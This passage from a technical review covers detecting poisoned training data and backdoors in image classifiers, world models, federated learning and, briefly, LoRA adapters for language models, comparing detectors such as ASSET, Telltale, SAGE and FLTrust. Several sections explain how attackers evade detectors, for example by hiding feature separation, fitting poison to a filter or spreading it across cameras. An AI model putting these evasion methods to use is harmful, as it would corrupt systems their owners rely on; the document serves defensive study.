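The server can also work without a trusted set by setting aside part of the uploads for testing and leaving out a device's own data when it tests that device. This helped while less than 25 per cent of the data were poisoned, but devices can collude. In one simulation, removing a compromised device's data lowered the measured accuracy from 89 to 78 per cent, because a second compromised device had contributed test points whose labels only the poisoned model predicted. The server can counter this by rechecking every device each time it removes one, but the number of tests then grows with the square of the number of devices.

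These methods suit attacks that lower accuracy, the only kind that Baracaldo and colleagues tested. A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, so removing the responsible camera may not measurably improve it. Signatures also don't protect against someone who tampers with what a sensor measures. In the paper's example, a factory manager releases a chemical beside an uncompromised air-quality sensor, which then signs the misleading reading.

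Provenance is still worth recording. If high loss-difference scores cluster in the images from one camera, the city knows where to send an inspector.

### Forcing poisoned and clean samples apart

More recent methods train a model only to separate poisoned data from clean data. Since nobody will use that model to classify signs, the server can train it in ways that would ruin an ordinary classifier.

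Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, use 1,000 trusted images without labels, and alternate between two opposed training steps. The first makes the model's outputs for a batch of trusted images as equal as possible across the classes, so that the model favours none of them. The second increases the loss on a batch of uploads. Together the steps pursue the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} L_{\text{var}}(x;\theta)\ -\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L_{\text{ce}}(x,y;\theta)$$

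where $D_b$ is the trusted set, $D$ is the set of uploads, $L_{\text{var}}$ is the variance of the model's outputs across classes, and $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. Clean uploads resemble the trusted images, so for them the two steps roughly cancel. Nothing in the first step offsets the effect of the second on a trigger, and the loss on poisoned images rises. With ten classes, a model that favours none gives every label a probability of 0.1. Clean images therefore end up with a loss near $\ln 10$, or 2.3, and poisoned images with a higher one.

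This simple version fails when poison is rare, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean images. It also fails when a model needs long training to learn the trigger, since by then it can memorise individual images. Pan and colleagues solve both problems by selecting suspects within each batch:

1. Run the batch through an ordinary model trained on the uploads, backdoor included, to obtain its outputs for each image.
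2. Train a small network on those outputs to return 0 for trusted images and 1 for uploads. Clean uploads resemble images with the target 0, so the network is unsure about them. Poisoned images resemble nothing in the trusted set, and the network returns 1 with confidence.
3. Apply the loss-increasing step only to the uploads with the most confident 1s, most of which should be poisoned.

To choose the final threshold, the server assumes that at most half of the uploads are poisoned. It sets aside the half with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the losses of the rest, and flags every upload whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that distribution.

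Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 attack settings and found that only ASSET was reliable in all of them, including against the clean-label attack from *Narcissus*. They also argue that a perfect detector must exist, because adding a trigger produces images that never occur in clean data. Their argument doesn't show how to find such a detector, and it doesn't apply to triggers that do occur in clean data, such as the racing stripe in a semantic backdoor.

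Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, propose, uses 250 to 2,000 trusted images to destroy what the model has learned about ordinary signs:

1. Train an ordinary model on the uploads. If they contain an effective backdoor attack, the model acquires the backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains uploads with their stated labels. The other contains trusted images with random wrong labels, drawn afresh each time.
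3. Discard the uploads with the highest loss and repeat with the remainder, so that the share of poison grows from round to round.
4. Flag the uploads whose stated label the final model still predicts.

The loss in the second step is

$$\ell = \frac{\ell_{\text{uploads}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong labels}}}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ above 2, so the wrong labels carry more weight than the uploads. They break the link between the appearance of a sign and its label. The link between the sticker and "speed limit" survives, because no trusted image has a sticker. The trusted images need no labels of their own, since the model from the first step can supply them.

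Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against nine attacks on a dataset of German traffic sign images. It detected 94.2 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 2.6 per cent of the clean ones. It detected every poisoned image in the clean-label attack with the wave pattern, while seven other detectors caught between 0.1 and 80.2 per cent.

The loss-difference score would be close to zero for those images, because a clean model predicts their labels from the signs alone. After confusion training, the model can predict the right label only from the wave pattern, not from the sign. A clean-label attack can therefore pass a direct comparison with a clean model and still be detectable by a method that uses the same trusted images differently.

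### Loss histories, and where the other two methods fail

Telltale, the method Gao, Peng and colleagues propose in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, does not need a trusted set. It uses the way an image's loss fluctuates during training. The server trains a model on the uploads in the usual way and records each image's loss after every pass over the data. It discards the record up to the point where training levels off, because poisoned and clean images differ more clearly after that. A small neural network compresses the rest, and a Fourier transform describes the fluctuations by their frequencies. A clustering algorithm then searches for images whose fluctuations differ from the others. The number of clusters does not have to be set in advance, so the algorithm can also put all the data in one cluster.

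Gao and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned images found, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus*, 0.05% of images poisoned | 90.7 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 8.3 | 95.5 / 0.6 |
| Backdoor that works on one class only | 73.4 / 37.5 | 96.8 / 2.4 | 97.6 / 0.5 |
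| Poison designed to resemble clean data inside the model | 65.3 / 24.6 | 93.5 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 2.0 |
| No poison at all | – / 37.0 | – / 6.6 | – / 1.2 |

The last row shows the most serious problem for ASSET, because most datasets are clean and the method would have discarded about 18,500 of the 50,000 images in this clean one. This is probably because ASSET looks for the most suspicious images in every batch, even when none are poisoned, and then raises their loss.

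Confusion training failed against *Narcissus*. Pan and colleagues explain that this attack's trigger is closely entangled with the natural features of the target class, so the wrong labels that disrupt the class also disrupt the trigger. The amount of poison probably matters too. Gao and colleagues used 25 poisoned images, but when Han and colleagues used 500, confusion training reduced the attack's success rate from 91.2 to 9.9 per cent.

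Telltale did best in every row, but Gao and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also invented Telltale. They write that Qi and colleagues had not tested confusion training on clean data, but Qi and colleagues' results table includes such a test, with false positive rates of 2.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 per cent on traffic signs. The 6.6 per cent that Gao and colleagues report for confusion training may partly reflect how they configured it. Three of their tests also exceeded the 0.61 per cent that their abstract gives as Telltale's highest false positive rate.

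Telltale also depends heavily on each stage of its processing. In one test, its false positive rate rose to 35.3 per cent without the compression network and to 40.1 per cent without the Fourier transform. With both, the rate for the same kind of attack was 0.17 per cent.

Some of the poison that Telltale misses is harmless. In an attack that slightly warps images, it missed 67 poisoned images, but the trained model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class, so those 40 had not implanted the backdoor. The method could also suit other kinds of sensor, because every trained model produces a loss. In tests on speech recordings, text and age estimation from photographs, it found at least 94.65 per cent of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 0.38 per cent of clean samples.

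### Searching with confirmed poison

Checking images closely enough to confirm that some are clean occasionally reveals a poisoned one. SAGE, a method Han and colleagues published in 2026, uses both the clean and the poisoned images confirmed this way. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

Since 22 images are too few to train a detector, Han and colleagues train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs in 100 classes. The extractor turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. In each training step, some images serve as labeled references, and training adjusts the extractor so that similarity to these references predicts the labels of the other images. The extractor thus learns to produce similar lists for images of the same class.

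The server then uses the finished extractor to compare each upload $i$ with every verified image $j$ and takes a weighted vote:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

$g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. The server removes an upload when the result is 0.5 or more.

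If an upload is equally similar to every image, the 20 clean images together get ten times the weight of the two poisoned ones. If it has one similarity to both poisoned images and another to all the clean ones, the server removes it only when its similarity to the poisoned images is higher by at least $\ln 10 / \tau$. Han and colleagues report two values of $\tau$ for what appear to be the same settings, about 13 and about 3.5. The required gap would be 0.18 with the first and 0.65 with the second, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1, so anyone who rebuilds the method should check the value of $\tau$.

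Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three of them target a single unaltered image, and each of these used 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and wrongly removed 0.6 to 1.0 per cent of the clean images. The attacks then succeeded in at most 1 of 20 trials, compared with 3 to 20 without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still reduced one attack's successes from 6 to 2 in 20 trials.

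The other four attacks plant backdoors. Three of them, the "Wicked" variants, select the images that contribute most to the attack and poison those. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and its last row gives the range of clean accuracy. FLARE is a detector that clusters images by their activations in all layers of a network.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training | FLARE |
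|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 80.7 | 7.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 76.1 | 7.2 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5–95.2 | 92.8–94.9 | 91.5–94.8 | 45.9–55.1 |

FLARE stops the attacks by discarding so much clean data that the resulting model is useless. SAGE offers the best compromise against the three Wicked attacks, but they still succeed between a quarter and half of the time, which would be unacceptable on a road, where the trigger could be a sticker.

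The small verified set can also be harder to obtain than its size suggests, because someone has to find the first poisoned images. If 1 per cent of uploads are poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200 images to find two. An inspector who misses 86 per cent of clean-label poison, as the annotators did in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, would need to examine about 1,400. Han and colleagues assume a slower, forensic examination, and in their experiments they already knew which images were poisoned.

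The clean examples also have to be chosen carefully. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

They acknowledge several other limitations. They did not test what happens if a poisoned image enters the clean part of the verified set. The extractor was trained on everyday photographs, so it may work less well on medical images, and other kinds of data would need separate tests. SAGE also relies on the unknown poison resembling the confirmed poison. An adaptive attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, and Han and colleagues have not measured how well it would work. The city would face the same problem if a second attacker used a different trigger.

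### Language models as inspectors

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose language models to screen samples. They took motion readings from phones and watches, labelled with activities such as walking or sitting, and swapped the labels. They then gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini a run of 100 or 500 readings with its label, and asked whether the label was wrong and, if so, what the right one was.

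Without any examples in the prompt, the three models detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the wrong labels, depending on the model and dataset. With a few examples of each activity, all three models detected all of them. However, Mithsara and colleagues showed the models only poisoned samples, so the experiment could not measure false positives, and a program that always answered "poisoned" would also have scored 100 per cent.

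The corrections are better evidence of ability than the detection rates. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 without examples rejected 97 per cent of the wrong labels, but the activity it proposed instead was right in only 13 per cent of those cases. It evidently rejected most labels without recognising the activity, and might well have rejected correct labels too. With one example of each activity, between 93 and 100 per cent of the corrections were right, which a model could hardly achieve without telling the activities apart.

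Each of these percentages is based on about 30 label swaps. The models are old, and current ones may do better, but showing that for any model would require a test that includes clean samples. The study did not include altered readings or triggers.

### Computing cost on an edge server

None of these studies measures the resources that screening uses on typical edge hardware. The methods differ mainly in how much training they require when new uploads arrive.

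| Method | Work for a new batch of uploads | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference | Train a model for each part of the uploads, then run two models on every image | – |
| Removing one device's data | Train a model with and without each device's data | – |
| ASSET | Train an ordinary model, then a detector with a small network inside each step | – |
| Confusion training | Train an ordinary model, then retrain it over several rounds | – |
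| Telltale | Train an ordinary model past the point where it levels off, then cluster the loss records | Up to 3 hours for a demonstration on prepared data |
| SAGE | Run a finished extractor once on every image | 4 minutes for 50,000 images |
| GPT-4 | Send one request for each run of readings | 12 to 25 seconds per reply |

SAGE is the only image method in the table that can screen a single upload on arrival without further training. Its extractor needs training only once, which took about 30 minutes on a server with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Screening took about 5 milliseconds per image on the same machine. An edge server 20 times slower would need about a tenth of a second per image, which is fast enough for 500 cameras that each send one image a minute.

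Telltale needs little storage, since 120 loss values for each of 50,000 images fit into about 24 megabytes, but the training takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues used 120 passes over the data in most of their CIFAR-10 tests and 400 for *Narcissus*. Their demonstration includes the loss records, so it runs on a laptop processor.

The language models were far too slow for continuous screening. In one dataset, 100 readings cover two seconds of movement, and GPT-4 took 21 to 25 seconds to assess them. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier took about 0.01 seconds and corrected the labels equally well on two of the three datasets, although it needed about 245,000 labelled readings for training. Using a remote language model also means sending people's sensor data to another company.

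The city could therefore run a screen that needs little computation on the edge server as images arrive, and apply a slower method overnight or in a data centre before each retraining. Qi and colleagues point out that the screening model need not be the deployed model, so a small network can clean the data for a larger one.

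## Poisoned samples that agree with the clean model

The loss-difference score has a ceiling that depends only on the clean model. The untrusted model cannot give a label a probability above 1, so

$$s(x,y) \le -\ln p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x)$$

If the clean model gives the stated label a probability of 95 per cent, the image cannot score above 0.05, however strong a backdoor it helps to plant. An image can exceed a threshold of 3 only if the clean model gives its label a probability below 5 per cent. Poisoned images with plausible labels therefore pass. Other screens use other signals, but attackers have found ways to remove several of those too, although doing so usually weakens the attack.

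### Correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images have correct labels. Suppose some training images of speed-limit signs carry a faint pattern, and the trained model learns that the pattern multiplies the odds of "speed limit" by 20. On these images, the sign itself is already strong evidence for the label, so the pattern only raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.997. On a stop sign that the model would otherwise give a 0.12 probability of being "speed limit", the same pattern raises that probability to 0.73. The backdoor therefore barely changes the model's output on the images the server screens, even though it has a large effect on the images the attacker is targeting.

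An attack can succeed with very little of this poison. *Narcissus* needed to alter at most 0.05 per cent of the training data, and the attacker needed to know only some examples of the target class. Its success rate was 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks that relied on the whole training set. When Gao and colleagues reproduced it with 25 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack succeeded on 98.0 per cent of triggered inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs was 93.1 per cent.

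They also found that the loss of these 25 images stayed above that of clean images during training. With an ordinary wrong-label trigger, the loss stays below that of clean images because the trigger is easy to learn. One family of detectors looks for images that a model learns too easily. In tests in *RPP* (2026), one such detector found 86.4 per cent of *BadNets* poison but 1.8 per cent of *Narcissus* poison.

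In *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues simulated ten devices that train a shared image classifier through a cloud server. Poisoned data from one hostile device were meant to make the model misclassify a single unaltered image, so the attack used no trigger. They report success in all ten trials with 1 per cent of that device's data poisoned, which is about 50 images if the devices divided 50,000 images equally. At that level the attack took 800 rounds of training, compared with 100 when all the device's data were poisoned.

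This result deserves less weight than the paper's abstract suggests. All devices had the same mix of data, and a tenth of them were hostile. The paper also has obvious errors, such as strings of ones where its table of rival results should give the number of training passes. It reports the similarity of poisoned images to the originals as 0.93 in the text but 0.6 in a table. The study makes it plausible that a small amount of correctly labelled poisoned data on one device can misdirect a shared model, but the 1 per cent figure is too unreliable to use for planning.

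Keeping the labels correct makes an attack less reliable and requires more access to the data. Yang and colleagues tested their detector, SCR, only on attacks that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Four clean-label attacks met this threshold on CIFAR-10, but three of them did not meet it on two datasets with more classes. Most of these attacks also require precise edits to stored images, which an attacker who has only stickers cannot make.

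The best response is to look for what poisoned images have in common, as ASSET, Telltale and SCR do. SCR found at least 99.9 per cent of the poison in each of the four attacks on CIFAR-10. But those attacks poisoned between 10 and 50 per cent of the target class, whereas the 25 *Narcissus* images make up 0.5 per cent of their target class. *Narcissus* is also not among the twelve attacks in SCR's main tests.

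### Internal features that no longer separate

Some detectors examine a trained network's internal features rather than labels. A network with a backdoor usually recognises clean speed-limit signs by their content and poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two form separate groups in its features. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, two widely used detectors, search each class for a second group.

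Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls training can remove this signal. They trained a network to classify clean images correctly, respond to the trigger, and produce features for triggered and clean images that were as similar as possible. Filtering with Spectral Signatures reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack to 1.5 per cent, and Activation Clustering reduced it to 1.9 per cent. Against the new attack, the success rates after filtering were 97.3 and 96.2 per cent, respectively. A city might face this attack if it downloads a pretrained model, but not if it trains its own.

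Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, achieved much the same without controlling the training. Their poison makes the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone, so the features of poisoned images mix trigger and content. The two versions, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, each used 150 mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors they tested, removed at least 96 per cent of the poison in six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9 per cent in Adaptive-Blend and none in Adaptive-Patch. After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0 per cent of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8 per cent.

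Hiding the separation weakens the attack. Suppressing it more strongly in Adaptive-Blend lowered SPECTRE's detection rate from 67.3 to 6.9 per cent and then to zero, but it also lowered the attack's success rate without any defence from 89.0 to 76.5 and then to 56.5 per cent. The attacker also has to limit the amount of poison, because with 1,000 wrong-label images instead of 150, the network learned the trigger so strongly that the attacks became much easier to detect.

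In adaptive poisoning, the images that teach the backdoor still carry wrong labels, so a good clean model should contradict them. Adaptive poisoning defeats a search for groups, and clean-label poison defeats a check of labels, but poison that passes one test may still fail the other. The city therefore has good reason to run both.

Later tests of Adaptive-Blend disagree sharply. The table gives the percentage of wrong-label poison that each detector found.

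| Detector | Qi and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | *RPP* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3 | – | 83.6 | – |
| SPECTRE | 6.9 | – | – | 83.4 |
| ASSET | – | 65.3 | 80.3 | – |
| Confusion training | – | 93.5 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Telltale | – | 95.3 | – | – |
| SCR | – | – | – | 98.6 |

The amount of poison explains part of this. Yang and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the data, more than three times as much as Qi and colleagues, and they also told SPECTRE which class was under attack and how many images were poisoned. These differences cannot explain the zero for confusion training, which in the same study found 98.6 per cent of Adaptive-Blend poison on CIFAR-100 and 85.0 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. Detection evidently depends on details of the set-up that nobody has identified. The two best figures also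 come from the detectors' own inventors. A city that wants to rely on one of these methods should test it on its own images and network.

SCR also removes images only from classes whose images share an unusually strong deviation compared with the other classes. Without this restriction, it would wrongly flag 47 to 63 per cent of clean images. The restriction assumes that the attacker has a single target class, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several classes to future work.

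Detectors that examine a finished model instead of its training data have also had mixed results. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the detector DQ recognised models poisoned with Adaptive-Patch but failed on LOTUS, an attack that uses different triggers for different groups of images. Another detector, MM-BD, failed on both. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), an extended version of MM-BD did well against Adaptive-Blend.

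### Poison fitted to the filter

The attacks described so far remove a signal that many detectors use. An attacker can also search for the most harmful data that a given filter will accept. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), against filters that remove points with a high loss, distant neighbours or other signs of abnormality. With 3 per cent poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. The same filters stopped earlier attacks that did not take them into account.

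Such an attacker has to know or guess the filter, and the search takes a lot of computation. If the filter is fitted to the uploads, it is also fitted to any poison among them, so a coordinated group of poisoned points can shift its definition of normal towards themselves. The defender can prevent this by fitting the filter to trusted data, though the attacker can still search for harmful data within the filter's limits.

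### Poison within the reference's margin of error

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, June 2026) measured how close poisoned data can come to a clean model's predictions. The attack targets world models, which predict what will happen next. A robot can use one to try out actions in simulation and pick the best. A developer trains a world model on a million clean records and later fine-tunes it on 5,000 new ones from a deployed machine. Each record holds a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. The attacker can change the recorded $s'$ in at most 10 per cent of the new records.

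The defender keeps the original model $P_{\psi_0}$ as a reference and measures how far each recorded outcome lies from its prediction, relative to the size of the prediction. Averaged over all the new records $\tilde{D}$, the deviation is

$$\delta_d = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,\tilde{s}')\in\tilde{D}} \frac{\lVert P_{\psi_0}(s,a)-\tilde{s}'\rVert_2}{\lVert P_{\psi_0}(s,a)\rVert_2}$$

where $\tilde{s}'$ is the outcome as recorded, altered or not. If the model predicts a state of length 10 and the record lies a distance of 0.5 away, that record contributes 0.05.

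The table shows five of the 12 simulated tasks that the researchers tested. The score is the total reward the robot collects. The last column is calculated from their figures. If only a tenth of the records changed, those records must have changed ten times as much as the average did.

| Task | Score, clean → poisoned | Average deviation, clean → poisoned | Implied rise in altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
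| Humanoid, walking | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | about 0 |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 → 2,771 | 0.056 → 0.056 | about 0 |
| Dog, running | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | about 0.01 |
| Arm playing football | 1,724 → 1,479 | 0.046 → 0.051 | about 0.05 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 → 806 | 0.028 → 0.034 | about 0.06 |

The published averages are rounded, so the last column could be off by 0.01 in either direction. In the first three tasks, the altered records deviated about as much as they had before they were altered, yet the running dog still lost a quarter of its score. In the cheetah task, the average rose by only 0.006, but if the altered records were typical to begin with, their deviation roughly tripled, from 0.028 to about 0.09. Screening records one at a time might have caught that increase, which barely shows in the average because 90 per cent of the records are untouched.

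The researchers also tried a detector that adds up deviations along a sequence of records. In one robot-arm task, it had an 86 per cent chance of ranking poisoned data above clean data when the attack was only lightly disguised. At the setting used in the main experiments, the chance fell to 51 per cent, no better than guessing. For the walking humanoid, it was 52 per cent. The average deviation hardly changed in either task, so the cheetah would have been a harder test for the attacker.

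This attack works because the reference is imperfect. Its predictions miss the clean records by about 3 to 9 per cent, and the attacker keeps the changes to about the size of these errors. A more accurate reference would force the attacker to make smaller changes to avoid detection.

The researchers applied TRIM, which filters during training by repeatedly setting aside the records with the largest deviations and training on the rest. In the walking task, the attack did more damage when TRIM discarded a fifth of the records than when no filter was used. They suspect that TRIM removed clean records and kept the poisoned ones. If it kept all 500 poisoned records and discarded 1,000 clean ones, the poisoned share would have risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Any screen that always discards a fixed fraction of the data risks the same outcome.

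Staying hidden makes the attack less damaging. Replacing the model outright cut the running dog's score to 270, compared with 478 for the poisoned data. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the victim model's exact parameters and could collect clean records from the same environment. The attack weakened when the same number of poisoned records sat in a larger set, and when the altered records had to be consistent with their neighbours, because each step in an unbroken sequence starts from the outcome of the previous one. A developer can therefore make hiding harder by storing whole sequences and checking that the steps match.

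Harm that can't be seen in the data may also show up in the trained model. In the robot-arm task, the fine-tuned model's error in operation was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model, but by the time this error appears, the robot is already acting on the poisoned model.

### A few images from many cameras

An attacker can also hide the source of the poisoned images, without changing the images themselves, by spreading them across many cameras. Suppose each of the city's 500 cameras uploads 100 images, 25 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, and the screen flags 90 per cent of poisoned images and 1 per cent of clean ones. An honest camera has one flagged image on average. If all the poisoned images come from one camera, that camera has about 23 flagged images and is easy to identify. If 25 cameras contribute one poisoned image each, they average about two flagged images, but about 125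 honest cameras also have two or more by chance, so the city cannot pick out the compromised cameras from these counts. Removing one camera's data and measuring the change in the model, as Baracaldo and colleagues do, would not identify them either, because one poisoned image changes the model too little.

The screen still flags 22 or 23 of the 25 poisoned images, however they are spread across the cameras. Spreading them hides the attacker from tests that count by device, but it does not hide an image that looks suspicious in itself. It also requires access to 5 per cent of the cameras, 50 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning on phones.

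Spreading the poison over time works similarly. If an attacker uploads one poisoned image a day, a detector that looks for groups of poisoned images within each day's uploads won't find any, but the images still accumulate in the training set. The city can screen the whole training set again before each retraining. It could also train only on recent data, which limits how much poison can build up but discards useful images of rare conditions.

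An attack may fail if it uses too few poisoned samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a language model to a new task. With 5 poisoned training examples, the most effective trigger tested worked 2 per cent of the time, the same as in a clean adapter. It worked 28 per cent of the time with 15 examples, 53 per cent with 20, and 100 per cent with 25. The minimum will differ for other models and attacks, and *Narcissus* shows that 25 images can also be enough for an image classifier.

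Using less poison does not hide it from every detector either. When Qi and colleagues reduced an ordinary blended-trigger attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0 per cent of them, and the attack success rate fell from 69.7 to 8.7 per cent. Small numbers may do more to hide clean-label poison, as the contrasting results of confusion training against *Narcissus* suggest.

### Must effective poison be an outlier?

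People often argue that poisoned samples are harmless if screening can't detect them. On this view, a model learns nothing from a sample that matches a clean model's predictions, so any poison that changes the model must deviate from the clean data, and a good enough screen will find it.

This argument is largely right for single samples. In a classifier trained in the usual way, each image raises the score of its label by an amount proportional to $1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives that label. For a stop sign labelled "speed limit" with a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. For a correctly labelled image with a probability of 0.95, it is only 0.05, so it takes about 20 such images to match one wrong label. The argument also holds for strong triggers. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the *BadNets* patch produced the clearest separation of any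 attack, and SPECTRE removed all of that attack's poisoned samples.

The argument fails when small forces add up. Four hundred images that each exert a force of 0.05 in the same direction exert a total force of 20, as much as 20 wrong labels. If the 400 forces pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. An attacker can therefore poison a model using only samples that each deviate no more than clean ones, as long as they all deviate in the same way.

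Two experiments support this. When Yang and colleagues changed SCR to score each image by the size of its deviation instead of its agreement with the suspect class's shared direction, the share of poison it found fell from 99.7 to 70.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9 to 16.0 per cent on CIFAR-100. In the world-model study, the researchers compared their attack with a version aimed in a random direction. The running dog scored 478 under their attack and 607 under the random version, although the average deviations were almost the same, at 0.052 and 0.051. However, the random version did slightly more damage in two of the 12 tasks.

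The argument can also fail for rare natural inputs. The racing stripe in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' example occurs on real cars, so striped cars can appear in clean data. If the attacker mislabels them, a clean model that has seen enough striped cars will give the wrong label a low probability. If it has seen hardly any, it may give the correct label a low probability too, and the comparison then can't separate poisoned images of striped cars from correctly labelled ones. Unusual clean images are common among false alarms. In two tests of Telltale, Gao and colleagues found that the trained model misclassified about 59 per cent of the clean images that Telltale had wrongly flagged.

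Han and colleagues attribute the difficulty to using only clean examples as the reference. These describe only clean data, so the defender has to treat every deviation as suspect. With a few confirmed poisoned images, the defender can see which deviations matter. Qi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they used knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best boundary through the network's features, clean and poisoned images still differed, even under their adaptive attacks. The four detectors, which had to find that boundary without this knowledge, missed at least 86 per cent of the poisoned images.

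## Screening device updates against a trusted update

In federated learning, the server has only the cameras' updates to screen. Unless secure aggregation hides them, the server can compute its own update from a trusted set and compare each camera's update with it, or apply a camera's update to the global model and test how the resulting model behaves on the trusted set.

### How FLTrust weighs an update

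An update is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, and an attacker who controls a camera's software can choose both. In plain averaging, a wrong direction pulls the model the wrong way, and a great length makes the pull stronger. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used an update from the server as the standard for both. Each round has five steps:

1. Each camera trains the current global model on its own images and sends its update $g_i$.
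2. The server trains the same model on its trusted set, with the same settings, and obtains the server update $g_0$.
3. The server scores each camera's update by how closely its direction agrees with that of $g_0$, and gives a score of 0 to any update that points away from it.
4. It stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, using the scores as weights, and adds the result to the global model.

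In symbols:

$$c_i=\frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert},\qquad t_i=\max(0,c_i),\qquad \bar g_i=\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i,\qquad g=\frac{\sum_i t_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The trust score $t_i$ equals $c_i$, with negative values set to 0. The formula does not include the number of images on a device, so a camera gains nothing by overstating it.

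Suppose the model has two parameters and the server update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Three cameras reply, two of them hostile.

| Camera | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 77% |
| Hostile, oversized | (−30, 40) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (−3, 4) | 23% |
| Hostile, opposed | (−6, −8) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |

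For the oversized update, the cosine is (3 × −30 + 4 × 40) / (5 × 50) = 0.28. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.96\,(4,3)+0.28\,(-3,4)}{0.96+0.28}\approx(2.42,\ 3.23)$$

A plain average of the three updates would be (−10.7, 11.7), which mostly reflects the oversized one. Rescaling prevents that update from dominating. If the updates kept their original lengths, the same trust scores would still give (−3.7, 11.4). Clipping negative scores to 0 removes the opposed update. Without clipping, that camera would have a weight of −1 and the weights would add up to only 0.24. Dividing by 0.24 would give (25, 33.3), more than eight times as long as the server update. A second opposed camera would make the sum of the weights negative and reverse the direction of the result.

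The camera with the oversized update still has 23 per cent of the weight. Without it, the result would be (4, 3); with it, the change in the first parameter falls from 4 to 2.42. The result lies exactly along the server update only because the two accepted updates happen to be at right angles. A hostile update closer to the server's direction would receive more weight.

Cao and colleagues tested the method with parts removed one at a time, on a handwritten-digit task with 100 devices, 20 of them hostile. The full method misclassified 5 or 6 per cent of test images, whatever the attack. Without clipping, the error was 28 per cent with no attack and at least 90 per cent under every attack. Without rescaling, the error was 94 per cent under a backdoor attack that enlarges its updates, but at most 8 per cent otherwise. Using the devices' data improved accuracy, since a server that trained alone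 on its 100 trusted images had an error of 21 per cent.

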